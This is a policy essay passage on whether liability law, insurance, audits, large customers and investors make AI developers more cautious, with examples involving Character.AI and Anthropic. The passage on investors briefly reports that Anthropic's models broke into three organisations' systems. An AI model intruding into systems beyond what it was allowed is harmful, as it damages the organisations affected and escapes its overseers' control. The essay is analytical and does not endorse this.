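A company that would have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if its leaders are not worried. Shared knowledge of a risk can help make companies pay, because courts, insurers and customers act on what they know.

Product liability has changed at least one decision about deployment. Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, and parents sued the company after children who used its chatbots harmed themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one of these cases proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a product. That October the company announced it would no longer let anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

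A broader case has had no such effect so far. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. Any public warning from these developers could become evidence that they knew of the danger, which might make them more careful but also less willing to discuss risks publicly.

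Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $100 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $15 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth the cost to society, but the developer would save money by refusing to take it.

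Insurance could make developers bear some of these costs earlier. An insurer that charged careful developers lower premiums would reward them every year, before any disaster. But insurers are withdrawing from some of these risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Excluding a risk gives developers no financial reward for reducing it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, but it still sells its models.

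Compulsory reporting and audits have a better record in other fields. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European ones. The outside audits in the White House Accord are voluntary, and no developer appears to have changed a release because of them.

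Large customers can set conditions when they buy AI, and those conditions may favour less caution. Moran mentions Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over the terms of military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The order changed where Claude was used, but it did so by punishing Anthropic for keeping limits. A government that wanted careful suppliers could use the same buying power to reward them.

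Investors have so far reacted more visibly to growth than to accidents. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October. Amodei's essay appeared during that period, but Yeni Şafak attributes the fall to slower growth and cheaper competitors. On their first day of trading, the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors already knew that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems. There is no sign that investors' reaction changed what the company released.

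Share prices are also a poor measure of how much investors fear extinction. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor gains nothing by paying less for the shares to account for that risk, because no one would be alive to benefit from the savings. An AI company's share price can therefore rise even when all its shareholders believe the company might destroy the world.
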